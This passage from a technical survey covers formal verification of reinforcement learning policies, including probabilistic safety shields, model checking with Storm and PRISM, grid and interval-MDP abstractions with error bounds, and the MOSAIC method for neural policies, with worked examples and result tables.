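where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. If three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5, the shield allows the first two and blocks the third. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

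A model with 10¹² states is still far too large to solve at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore analyse each decision separately, including only the states within ten steps of it. They also compute the risk from each ghost separately, then combine the results. This produces many models of roughly a million states each. The combined estimate may understate the risk, because the best escape from one ghost can lead towards another.

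| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build shield (seconds) | Average score, without and with shield | Win rate, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

The figures cover the first 300 games of training. The shield improved the score in every maze but barely raised the win rate against three or four ghosts, which can surround the player over more than ten steps. In the other test case, a warehouse where forklifts must not collide, shielding the eight crossings closest to the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

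These results show that shields help a program learn, but they don't bound the probability of being caught over a whole game. Jansen and colleagues point out that the risk of each action is calculated as if later choices will be safe, so a series of bad choices may still fail with high probability. They consider a stricter rule, with risk calculated for the worst later choices, but it could leave the player with no permitted action.

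*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how risks add up. A system makes two choices in a row, each between a cautious action and one that fails immediately with probability 0.1. It then faces an unavoidable 0.1 probability of failure. The total probability of failure is 0.19 with one risky action and 0.271 with two, so under a limit of 0.2 the system can take either risky action but not both. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both because it evaluates each action without regard to the risks already taken.

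They also prove that no shield can guarantee an intermediate limit without interfering with some safe policy. In their counterexample, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one action is harmless and the other is certain to cause failure. Under a limit of 0.5, a policy may take the fatal action in one state but not in both. During a run, however, the shield observes only the state that occurs. If it allows the fatal action in both states, a policy that takes it in both will always fail. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a policy that takes it only in that state and is therefore within the limit.

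Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that guarantee the failure probability stays within the limit but block some safe policies. They begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions, and add permissions one at a time from recorded runs. After each addition, they compute the worst failure probability of any policy the shield would allow, and undo the addition if that probability exceeds the limit. In a power-management model with 797 states, one policy failed with probability 0.479 without a shield. Under a limit of 0.05, a variant of the δ rule left that probability unchanged. The new shield reduced it to 0.05 while allowing 85% of the policy's actions, compared with 77% for a shield that tolerated no risk. The largest model in these tests had about 87,000 states.

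The guarantee requires full knowledge of the MDP. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by learning the MDP from data, so its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Neither method makes the original δ-shield suitable for continuous systems. Jansen and colleagues write that probabilistic guarantees for continuous MDPs require additional assumptions.

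### Checking a policy after training

A model checker can also verify a finished policy. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for policies that choose their actions at random. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The closed loop then moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), added up over all actions a.

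In the worked example, the policy chooses to move up from the first state with probability 0.3, and that move leads to the second state with probability 0.2. The move therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of going from the first state to the second.

The program starts at the initial state, computes the policy's action probabilities there, and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is a finite Markov chain, a random system with no choices left to make, which Storm can check. The calculation uses only the neural network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't restrict this method the way it restricts bound propagation.

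They trained three policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared their method with two alternatives. One checks a simplified version of the policy that always takes the most probable action. The other ignores the policy and checks the whole MDP.

| Environment and probability computed | Most probable action only | Full random policy | Whole MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
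| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: colliding within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The simplified policy, which takes only the most probable actions, never collides. The trained policy is certain to collide eventually, because a small chance of a bad move can recur over an infinite horizon until the move happens. An engineer who checked only the simplified policy would have missed this failure.

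The last column gives the highest probability that any policy could produce, so we can learn little from it about the trained policy. Storm computes it in at most two seconds, even for the largest model. Gross and Spieker report that checking takes negligible time in their method too. Nearly all of the 1,325 seconds is spent building the chain, which includes querying the network in every state.

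The state counts also show how quickly such models grow. Avoidance has one agent and two moving obstacles on a grid. Its 15,625 states equal 25³, the number of ways to place three objects on 25 squares. A third obstacle would raise the count to 390,625. On a grid of 100 squares, the original three objects would have a million arrangements.

According to Gross and Spieker, the policy must choose its action from the current state alone, and both states and actions must be discrete. Within those limits, the result is exact apart from small numerical errors and can cover an infinite horizon. It also depends on the MDP being an accurate model of the environment.

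Later papers extend the method. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines it with an analysis of which neurons are active together. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models that choose actions, and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies it to policies that run on noisy quantum hardware.

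In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a small policy network directly, without training. Storm checks the policy, and if it falls short, the language model receives the computed probability and tries again. In all 18 runs, across three environments, the first version achieved the best possible probability.

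A separate test used a stricter requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, it did again. A policy can evidently fail because of mistakes in only a few states. The states in this work are lists of whole numbers, and the network has one output for each available action, so the models remain finite.

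### What rounding to a grid loses

If we round a continuous system's state to the nearest point on a grid and run a model checker on the resulting model, the result will be correct for the grid but may be false for the original system.

Suppose a vehicle starts at position 0 and drifts 0.04 per step towards an unsafe region that begins at position 1. It enters the region after 25 steps. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the first step takes the vehicle to 0.04, which rounds back to 0. The vehicle therefore never moves in the grid model, and its probability of ever being unsafe is zero. A spacing of 0.05 fixes this because 0.04 rounds up to 0.05, but a drift of 0.02 would still round to 0 on the finer grid.

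Noise makes the error less obvious. In the running example, the state moves from x to 0.5x + w, the target is |x| ≤ 0.3 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1. Suppose we treat everything between the two sets as a single state, represented by its midpoint, |x| = 0.65. From there, the system reaches the target in one step with probability 0.449 and the unsafe set with probability 0.00037. Otherwise it stays in between, and the same probabilities apply at the next step. Solving the equation as before gives an eventual failure probability of 0.00037/(0.449 + 0.00037), or about 0.0008.

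The model assigns that figure to every starting state between the two sets. But from x = 0.99, the true system has a probability of 0.0058 of entering the unsafe set on its first step alone. The model's figure for this state is therefore too low by a factor of at least seven, even though Storm would solve the model's equations without error. A finer grid would normally give a more accurate figure, but without a proven bound on the error, nobody can tell whether it is accurate enough.

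A neural policy makes this worse because its action may vary within a grid cell. Gross and Spieker can query the network once per state because each state is a single point. With grid cells, a sound method has to bound the error over the whole cell or use the worst case within it. For example, Wicker and colleagues compute a proven lower bound for each cell on the reach-avoid probability from any point inside it.

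### Why the list of actions must be finite

Value iteration finds the best action in a state by trying each one, and a shield stores a risk for each action. Neither is possible if the action is a thrust that can take any value between two limits, because there are infinitely many such values.

For a policy that chooses its thrust at random from a continuous range, the sum over actions in Gross and Spieker's formula becomes an integral. If each thrust leads to a different next state, the chain also has infinitely many states, and building it never ends. A deterministic policy on a finite state space uses at most one action per state, so in principle a model checker could handle it even if the actions came from a continuous range. But the tools require a finite list of actions, because the model describes each action separately and the network has one output for each.

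Rounding the actions doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the policy. In the running example, the policy chooses u = −0.2 at x = 0.4 and reaches the target in one step with probability 0.685. If the list contains only −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the nearest action is 0, and the probability falls to 0.31. A proof about the rounded policy can be used if the engineer deploys that policy, but it doesn't apply to the trained policy.

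## Continuous models with known noise: grids and interval abstractions

A model checker can solve a grid model exactly, but the result applies to the original system only if someone bounds the error the grid introduces. Control theorists had worked on bounding this error for more than a decade before 2021. They usually start from a known transition kernel, such as an equation of motion with Gaussian noise of a given variance, and keep both the continuous state and the probabilities.

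### When an optimal policy exists

Abate and colleagues worked out much of the theory for safety, which requires the system to stay inside a safe set for N steps. The backward recursion is almost the same as for the reach-avoid probability, but it starts from the value 1 everywhere in the safe set. They prove that it gives the correct probability for any fixed policy, including one that uses a different rule at each step, as long as each rule is measurable. This mild technical condition makes the integrals well defined, and ordinary neural networks meet it.

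For synthesis, the recursion gives a probability that policies can approach as closely as we like but might not reach. In the running example, the best action from x = 0.4 with one step left is −0.4. Suppose the motor allows only actions strictly greater than −0.3. Then −0.29 is better than −0.28, −0.299 is better still, and no action is best. If the motor also allows −0.3 itself, that action is optimal.

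Abate and colleagues give a condition that rules out such cases. It concerns the set of actions for which the expected value at the next step is at least some number λ. If this set is compact (closed and bounded, when actions are lists of real numbers) for every safe state, every step and every λ, an optimal policy exists. In the running example, any closed and bounded range of thrusts meets the condition, because Gaussian noise makes the expected value change smoothly with the action. A finite list of actions always meets it.

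Their example is a heating system for two rooms. Each room has a heater, but only one heater can run at a time. Both rooms should stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, or 60 steps, while it is 6 °C outside. The policy can command the system to heat the first room, the second room or neither. A command to switch works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and puts the system in the wrong mode with probability 0.1. They map the starting temperatures from which the best policy succeeds with probability at least 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 0.97. The best policy hardly changes over time until the last few steps, so an engineer could use a single fixed rule with little loss.

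The theory therefore allows continuous actions, but the example has only three actions and considers only safety. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* extends the recursion to reach-avoid requirements and adds an adversary who tries to prevent success. Its algorithm computes the highest probability of success that a policy can guarantee against any adversary.

### Bounding the error of a grid

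The recursion is exact, but a computer can't store a value for each of infinitely many states. Soudjani and Abate, in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification*, replace the closed loop with a finite Markov chain and bound the resulting error. They divide the safe set into cells and pick one representative point in each. The chain's probability of moving from one cell to another is the closed loop's probability of moving from the first cell's representative point into the second cell. One extra state, which the chain never leaves once it enters, stands for everything outside the safe set.

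The bound depends on how quickly the density of the next state changes with the current state. Let h be a Lipschitz constant for this, so that moving the current state by a distance d changes the density at any point by at most hd. Let δ be the diameter of the largest cell. The error in the probability of staying safe for N steps is then at most

N × h × (volume of the safe set) × δ.

Two states in the same cell are at most δ apart, so their densities differ by at most hδ at each point. Integrating over the safe set multiplies this bound by the set's volume, and each of the N steps can add an error of this size. The theorem covers safety, but the same reasoning works for reach-avoid requirements if no cell crosses the edge of the target.

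In the running example, the next state has a normal density centred on 0.5x with standard deviation 0.2. The density at a fixed point changes fastest when that point is one standard deviation from the centre, which gives h = 0.5 × 0.242/0.2² ≈ 3.02, where 0.242 is the standard normal density at 1. The safe set, |x| < 1, has length 2, so the bound over 50 steps is 50 × 3.02 × 2 × δ, or about 302δ. Keeping the error below 0.01 requires cells at most 0.000033 wide, which means about 60,500 cells for a single state variable.

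This is far more than the problem requires. With 100 cells, each 0.02 wide, the bound is about 6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet these cells are narrow compared with the noise, which has standard deviation 0.2, so the chain would give almost exactly the true failure probability, which is below 0.0008. The bound is loose because it applies the steepest slope of the density everywhere.

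Soudjani and Abate derive several tighter bounds. The tightest integrates the difference between the two densities directly instead of multiplying its largest value by the volume. In the running example, this reduces the number of cells to about 20,000. The integrals take a long time to compute in higher dimensions. For a model of gene regulation with three variables, 64 cells and ten steps, the basic bound with slopes computed cell by cell is 1,577 and takes three minutes to compute. The integral bound is 13.5 and takes 17.9 hours. Neither bound is useful on such a coarse grid, since the error in a probability can't exceed 1.

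They also use small cells only where needed. Their adaptive algorithm finds the cell with the largest error, cuts it in half along its longest side, and repeats until every error is below the limit. In their tests with two, three and four state variables, it always needed fewer cells than a uniform grid for the same guaranteed error.

Reducing the noise makes these bounds worse. If the standard deviation in the running example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the density becomes taller and steeper, h quadruples, and the grid needs about 242,000 cells, even though the system is safer.

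### Interval MDPs

Another approach puts the error into the finite model itself by using an interval MDP. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a lower and an upper limit, instead of a single number, on the transition probability for each state, action and next state. A distribution over next states is allowed if it respects all the limits and its probabilities add up to 1.

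For a cell s, an action u and a next cell s′, the limits are

lowest = min T(s′ | x, u) and highest = max T(s′ | x, u), taken over all states x in s.

The true distribution from any state in the cell therefore lies within the limits. When we verify a given policy, π(x) replaces u and no choice of action remains, so the model is an interval Markov chain.

The running example has a cell from 0.7 to 0.9. From x = 0.7, the next state has mean 0.35, and the unsafe set begins 3.25 standard deviations above that mean, so the probability of entering it is 0.0006. From x = 0.9, the mean is 0.45 and the unsafe set begins 2.75 standard deviations above it, so the probability is 0.0030. Every other state in the cell gives a probability between these two. The same calculation for the other possible outcomes gives the following limits.

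| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Lower bound on success with one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.227 | 0.401 | 1 |
| Between the target and the unsafe set | 0.599 | 0.771 | 0.159 |
| Unsafe set | 0.0006 | 0.0030 | 0 |

Robust value iteration adds one step to each round of the backward recursion, which is to find the allowed distribution with the lowest expected value. It first assigns every next state its lowest probability, and here these add up to 0.826. It then distributes the remaining 0.174, starting with the worst outcome and moving to the next worst whenever one reaches its upper limit. The unsafe set and the region in between both end up at their upper limits, and the target stays at its lower limit. The value is 0.227 + 0.771 × 0.159 ≈ 0.349, so from any state in the cell, the system reaches the target safely within two steps with probability at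 least 0.349.

Assigning the probability in the opposite order, with the highest value for each region, gives an upper bound of 0.856. The two bounds don't show whether a requirement of at least 0.5 is met. Splitting the region in between at |x| = 0.7 and repeating the calculation raises the lower bound to 0.510, which shows that it is. The true probability from x = 0.9, the worst state in the cell, is about 0.663, so a finer grid would raise the bound further.

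In this small example, the worst allowed distribution is the true one from x = 0.9. In larger models, it may combine limits from different states in the cell, so no single state produces it. The bound is then looser but still sound. For synthesis, each round finds the worst case for every action and keeps the action with the best worst-case result. According to Riccardi and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both support this calculation.

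Intervals can be far tighter than the Lipschitz bound on the same grid. With the 100 cells of width 0.02, allowing for the worst state in a cell is like displacing the system by up to 0.02 before each step. The closed loop halves every displacement at the next step, so the total effect never exceeds 0.01 + 0.005 + …, or 0.02. The worst case is therefore no worse than moving the edge of the unsafe set from 1 to 0.98. This gives an upper bound of less than 0.0012 on the probability of failure over 50 steps, compared with the useless 6 from the Lipschitz bound. In a system that amplifies displacements, the intervals would lose accuracy much faster.

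Intervals also work for an infinite horizon, where the Lipschitz bound is not useful because it grows with every step. *IMPaCT*, a software tool by Wooding and Lavaei (2024), builds interval models in parallel and computes bounds for infinite-horizon safety and reach-avoid requirements.

### Computing the intervals

In *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015) developed a complete procedure of this kind for noise with bounded support. (They call an interval MDP a bounded-parameter MDP.) The procedure begins with a coarse grid and sorts the cells into those that certainly meet the requirement, those that certainly don't, and those that might. It then refines the grid to reduce uncertainty in the last group, and stops when the upper and lower bounds for each of these cells differ by less than 0.05.

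They tested it on linear systems with two state variables. In the synthesis test, the policy can switch among three sets of dynamics, so it has three actions.

| Task | States in the final model | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the chance of hitting an obstacle at the next step is below 0.05 | 310 | 4.8 |
| Verify that the system reaches its destination safely with probability at least 0.90 | 1,163 | 51.4 |
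| Find the policy with the best lower bound for reaching the destination safely | 4,489 | 369.6 |

The last task took 369.6 hours, or more than 15 days, on a four-core desktop computer. Choosing the policy took only 2.2 of those hours, and building and refining the model took almost all the rest. In the verification tests, numerical integration took most of the time, because each interval requires the smallest and largest values of an integral over a whole cell.

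Most of this work is unnecessary if each state variable has its own independent Gaussian noise and the cells are boxes. The probability of landing in a box is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each a difference of two values of Φ. Riccardi and colleagues note that this makes the limits efficient to compute. In *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues build interval MDPs for systems with linear dynamics whose state may also have a discrete part. For both finite and infinite horizons, they find the policy with the highest probability of meeting the requirement in the finite model and apply it to the original system.

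Nonlinear dynamics make it harder to find the extreme values within a cell, but it is enough to bound them by enclosing the mean of the next state in a box and taking the best and worst cases over that box. Bound propagation provides such a box even if the dynamics are a neural network. Suppose we can prove only that the network's predicted mean lies between 0.3 and 0.5 for every state in a cell. With the noise of the running example, the probability of entering the unsafe set is then between 0.0002 and 0.0062.

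These methods require the distribution of the noise, which engineers may not know. Badings (2025) points out that as systems become more complex, the transition probabilities become uncertain and many existing algorithms no longer apply. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021), for example, replaces the known distribution with samples. The resulting intervals are "probably approximately correct", meaning that they hold with a confidence that the user chooses.

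If none of 1,000 sampled disturbances would carry the system from a given state into the unsafe set, we can be 99% confident that the true probability of entering it is below 0.0046. If 10,000 such statements must all hold with 99% confidence, the basic method is to allow each one a 1-in-a-million chance of being wrong, which raises the limit to 0.0137. A sampled interval MDP can be valid for noise of any shape, but proving very small failure probabilities with it takes a great many samples.

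### Continuous actions

Riccardi and colleagues observe that existing methods mostly divide the state space into cells and restrict the actions to a grid. Each action in the finite model corresponds to one fixed action of the real system. The resulting policy is a lookup table that assigns the same action to every state in a cell.

Unlike rounding the actions of a trained policy, this doesn't invalidate the lower bound, because the system executes the actions in the table. But it can reduce performance. If the only actions in the running example are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the best one from x = 0.4 with one step left is −0.5, which hits the target with probability 0.819. The best continuous action, −0.4, hits it with probability 0.866. An upper bound calculated for the three actions also wouldn't apply to policies that use others.

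The abstraction of Riccardi and colleagues assigns a small set of actions to each action in the finite model. Its limits then have to cover every state in the cell together with every action in the set:

lowest = min T(s′ | x, u) and highest = max T(s′ | x, u), taken over all x in s and all u in the set.

The guarantee then covers any policy that always chooses from the permitted set for its current cell. Riccardi and colleagues use this freedom to save energy or improve some other measure of performance while the system is running. At each step, their program plans a short way ahead and picks an action from the set that serves this goal. If it finds no solution, any action in the set still preserves the guarantee. In their experiments, this method improved performance and only slightly reduced the guaranteed probability.

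In the running example, the policy u = −0.5x chooses actions between −0.45 and −0.35 on the cell from 0.7 to 0.9. The table shows how the probability of entering the unsafe set depends on what the calculation includes.

| Action assumed in the cell | Range of the next mean | Probability of entering the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly −0.5x | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.0006 to 0.0030 |
| −0.4 everywhere | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.0002 to 0.0062 |
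| Anything from −0.45 to −0.35 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.0001 to 0.0122 |

The last interval is the widest because it allows combinations of x and u that never occur, such as x = 0.9 with u = −0.35, as the separate intervals in reachable-set calculations do.

The last row also suggests a way to verify a neural policy. If bound propagation proves that the network's action always lies within the permitted set for each cell, the guarantee of Riccardi and colleagues applies to the network, even if its actions are continuous and regardless of how it was trained. But a safe network may fail this test, because the permitted sets come from a policy that a different algorithm chose. Building the intervals from the network's own actions avoids that problem, and Bacci and Parker do this for policies with finitely many actions.

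### How grids grow with dimension

A grid with m intervals along each axis has mⁿ cells for n state variables, so the number of cells grows exponentially with n. Error bounds can make the growth even steeper, because each extra variable may also require finer cells. For two independent copies of the running example, with the same error of 0.01 over 50 steps, the basic Lipschitz bound requires about 341,000 intervals along each axis, or about 116 billion cells, up from 60,500 for one copy. Even the integral bound requires about 800 million cells.

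Cutting cells adaptively helps less in higher dimensions. Soudjani and Abate prove that each cut along the longest side leaves a cell with at most √(1 − 3/(4n)) times its previous diameter, where n is the number of state variables. A cut therefore halves the diameter when there is one variable, but may reduce it by as little as 6.5% when there are six.

Soudjani and Abate test their adaptive algorithm on systems with up to six state variables, over ten steps. These tests compare grid sizes and are weaker as proofs of safety. In the six-variable test, each variable must stay between −1 and 1, and the noise has variance 1. Even from the best possible position, the system stays within these limits for one step with probability 0.683⁶, or about 0.10. Its chance of staying within them for ten steps is therefore at most about one in ten billion, so it would fail any useful safety requirement.

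An interval MDP must also store the transitions between cells. Riccardi and colleagues model a simple car with three state variables (two for position and one for heading) and two continuous actions (turning and speed). They divide the state space into 20 × 20 × 11 = 4,400 cells and use 7 × 5 = 35 sets of actions, which makes 154,000 combinations of cell and action. Each combination can lead to up to 4,400 cells, so there could be 678 million pairs of probability limits. Many of these are zero because the car can't cross the whole area in one step.

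*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, by Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, uses a more compact model for nonlinear systems, called an orthogonally decoupled interval MDP. It keeps separate limits for each coordinate and multiplies them when needed. On a grid like the car's, each combination would need at most 20 + 20 + 11 = 51 pairs of limits instead of 4,400. This saves a lot of memory, but the recursion must still compute a value for each of the 4,400 cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension.

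Faster hardware, such as the parallel processors that Wooding and Lavaei's tool uses, only delays the problem. In a six-variable system, halving the width of the cells multiplies the number of cells by 2⁶ = 64 and the number of possible transitions by 4⁶ = 4,096. If the work grew in proportion to the number of transitions, a computer a thousand times faster would not make up for even one halving.

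According to *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026), methods that divide the state space are typically limited to four or five state variables unless the problem has a special structure. Hoshino and Nakahira avoid a grid by training a neural network to approximate the highest reach-avoid probability, and they demonstrate the method on a drifting car with an eight-dimensional state that includes time. Unlike the lower bound from an interval MDP, the network's approximation may be too high.

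A third option is to search for a certificate, a single function of the state whose properties prove the bound without a finite model. Riccardi and colleagues consider certificates and abstractions the two main approaches to synthesis for stochastic systems, but say that certificates are hard to find.

### What this work means for the claim of 2021

Of the control work from before 2021, the tests by Soudjani and Abate come particularly close to what Wicker and colleagues described as missing. Their policy is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control rule that computes the action as a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. The action is therefore continuous, the noise is Gaussian, and the error bound is sound. Soudjani and Abate verify a given policy instead of constructing one.

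Wicker and colleagues knew this work. Their journal version cites both Abate and colleagues and Soudjani and Abate, and Laurenti, Abate and Kwiatkowska co-wrote both that paper and the one by Cauchi and colleagues on interval MDPs. The 2021 claim therefore presumably concerns only reinforcement learning.

The first of two remaining differences is where the model comes from. The control methods mostly assume that an engineer can write down the transition kernel, whereas Wicker and colleagues learn it from data with a Bayesian neural network. The formulas for Gaussian noise then no longer apply directly.

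The other difference is that most work on interval MDPs constructs its own policy, as a table with one action or a set of actions per cell. The recursion of Abate and colleagues also holds for a neural policy, but the error bounds depend on how steeply the policy's actions change. In the running example, the closed loop moves the mean by 0.5 for each unit of change in x. If a neural policy's action could change by up to 10 units for each unit of x, the mean could move by up to 11, or 22 times as much. The basic Lipschitz bound would then require 22 times as many cells, or about 1.3 million for one state variable. Bound propagation can do better by examining the network's actual behaviour in each cell, but it needs small cells where the actions vary sharply, and the number of cells to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

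## Neural policies with finitely many actions: Bacci and Parker's abstractions

A policy that chooses from a short list of actions is easier to analyse than one that chooses from a continuous range, because we can divide the state space into regions where it always makes the same choice. Bacci and Parker based their 2020 method, MOSAIC (MOdel SAfe Intelligent Control), on this idea. Of the three works in the 2021 comparison, theirs is closest to the continuous, random case.

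MOSAIC takes a deterministic neural policy, a known deterministic environment and a fault model. For each action, the fault model lists the sequences of actions that the machine might carry out, with their probabilities. For example, if a motor ignores one command in ten, it carries out no action with probability 0.1 and the intended action with probability 0.9. Each possible sequence leads to exactly one next state, so every state of the closed loop has only finitely many possible successors (finite branching), even though the state space is continuous.

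Bacci and Parker compute an upper bound on the probability of entering a failure state within a fixed number of steps. The bound holds for every starting state in a region, whereas Gross and Spieker build their finite chain outwards from a single initial state.

### From boxes of states to a finite model

A variant of the running example shows the procedure. The next state is still x + u and the unsafe set is still |x| ≥ 1, but there is no Gaussian noise and the only actions are −0.7, 0 and 0.7. The policy chooses −0.7 if x is above 0.3, 0.7 if x is below −0.3, and 0 in between. With probability 0.2, the motor carries out the chosen action twice in one step. The system starts between 0 and 0.5, and the horizon is two steps.

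MOSAIC first splits the starting box at 0.3, so that the policy chooses one action throughout each piece. It then applies every possible fault to each piece. The piece from 0 to 0.3 stays where it is, since doing nothing twice has no effect. The piece from 0.3 to 0.5 moves to the box from −0.4 to −0.2 with probability 0.8 and to the box from −1.1 to −0.9 with probability 0.2. The second box overlaps the unsafe set, so MOSAIC counts all of it as failure.

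The same steps apply to each new box until the horizon ends. In the box from −0.4 to −0.2, the policy pushes right if x is below −0.3 and otherwise does nothing. A double push would carry the states below −0.3 to between 1.0 and 1.1, so they fail with probability 0.2. The worst case over two steps is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The boxes and transitions form a finite MDP. Because the policy is fixed, the choices in this MDP represent uncertainty about where in a box the true state lies. In the starting box, one choice stands for the states up to 0.3, which never fail, and the other for the states above 0.3, which have a bound of 0.36. The starting state is unknown but not random, so we have no probabilities for averaging the two.

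MOSAIC uses the model checker PRISM to find the highest failure probability over all the choices. For any true starting state, the correct way of choosing is to pick the piece that contains the true state at every step. The maximum includes this way of choosing, so it can't be lower than the true failure probability.

The formal proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the bound holds because any box that contains a failure state counts as failing. With k steps left, the correct piece has the same action as the true state, and therefore the same fault probabilities. Each successor box also contains the corresponding true successor, so if the bound holds for those boxes with k − 1 steps left, it holds for the current box with k steps left.

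The bound can be loose because the states in a box share the worst outcome. In the example, states above 0.4 never fail. From x = 0.45, a single push ends at −0.25, where the policy stops, and a double push ends at −0.95, just outside the unsafe set. The states above 0.4 still receive the bound of 0.36 because they share a box with states between 0.3 and 0.4, which fail with that probability.

Refinement reduces this looseness by splitting the starting boxes whose bounds are too high and rebuilding the model from the pieces. Halving the starting box at 0.25 gives the left half a bound of zero. Two more rounds of halving cut the right half into four pieces, and the piece from 0.4375 to 0.5 also gets a bound of zero. The method has then proved 62.5% of the starting region safe, while 80% of it is actually safe.

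### Finding where the network chooses each action

The example policy's definition included its decision boundaries, but for a neural network, MOSAIC has to find them. The networks in the experiments have one output for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output. To find where the policy takes action a, Bacci and Parker add a final layer whose output is negative if the policy takes a and positive if it takes any other action.

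Bound propagation then computes lower and upper limits on this output over a box. If the upper limit is below zero, the network chooses action a everywhere in the box, and if the lower limit is above zero, it never does. Otherwise the algorithm halves the box along its longest side and tests both halves. It continues until it has classified every piece or reached a preset precision. Where a boundary between two actions runs diagonally, boxes cannot follow it exactly, so thin pieces along it may remain undecided. A sound analysis must allow for every action that the network might choose in those pieces.

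The environment model also has to work on whole boxes. Bacci and Parker use interval arithmetic to compute a box that is certain to contain the next state of every point in the current box. This restricts the method to equations of motion that interval arithmetic can handle. To save time, the program stores analysed boxes in a searchable tree and queries the network only about new areas.

### Seven steps of a pendulum and a cartpole

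Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two balancing problems. In the pendulum problem, the policy pushes a pivoting pole left or right, and the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. In cartpole, the pole stands on a cart that the policy moves left or right, so the state also includes the cart's position and speed. Each policy is a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained with the standard deep Q-learning algorithm. Each action has a 0.2 probability of executing twice.

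| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon (steps) | 7 | 7 |
| States in the finite model | Up to about 160,000, or 225,000 after 50 refinement steps | Up to about 75,000 |
| Time (minutes) | About 50 | About 30 |

For the pendulum, the first model gave a failure bound of 0 for part of the starting region, and refinement enlarged that part. A bound of 0 means that no pattern of faults can cause a failure within seven steps, however likely the faults are. A reachable-set calculation that included both outcomes of every action could have proved the same thing. The probabilities add information only where the bound is between 0 and 1.

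For cartpole, most of the starting region had an upper bound close to zero. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which covers this work, reports a few outliers that reach 0.33. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, so these outliers could be dangerous starting states or loose estimates. Bacci and Parker list lower bounds as future work.

The main weakness is the short horizon. Bacci reports that the pendulum analysis timed out for every horizon longer than seven steps, while the training runs lasted up to 1,000. With two outcomes per action, a starting box leads to 2⁷ = 128 boxes after seven steps and more than a million after 20, even if the policy never requires a split. Each split increases the number further. Some boxes may coincide or overlap, but the growth remains exponential.

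Cartpole has twice as many state variables as the pendulum but produced a smaller model, so the number of variables is evidently not the only difficulty. The abstraction is also much faster than listing every state. When Bacci tried enumerating states to three decimal places, horizons beyond six steps took more than five hours.

### Policies that choose their actions at random

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that give each action a probability. Such a policy can be harder for an opponent to predict and can help when information about the state is incomplete. MOSAIC can't handle these policies because the probabilities usually change whenever the state does, so splitting a box never produces a piece with the same probabilities throughout.

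Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by bounding the probabilities instead of requiring them to be constant. For each region and each action, they compute lower and upper limits on the probability that the policy chooses that action anywhere in the region, which gives a finite model called an interval MDP. The true probabilities at any state lie within these limits, so the highest failure probability over all the allowed distributions is a sound upper bound. The environment is deterministic and has no faults, so each state has at most one successor per action.

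The network computes a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of action j = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ), added up over all actions i,

where zⱼ is the logit of action j. Bacci's thesis explains how to bound the logits with mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of optimisation in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron with input y and output z gets an extra variable t, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

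z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y + Mt, z ≤ M(1 − t).

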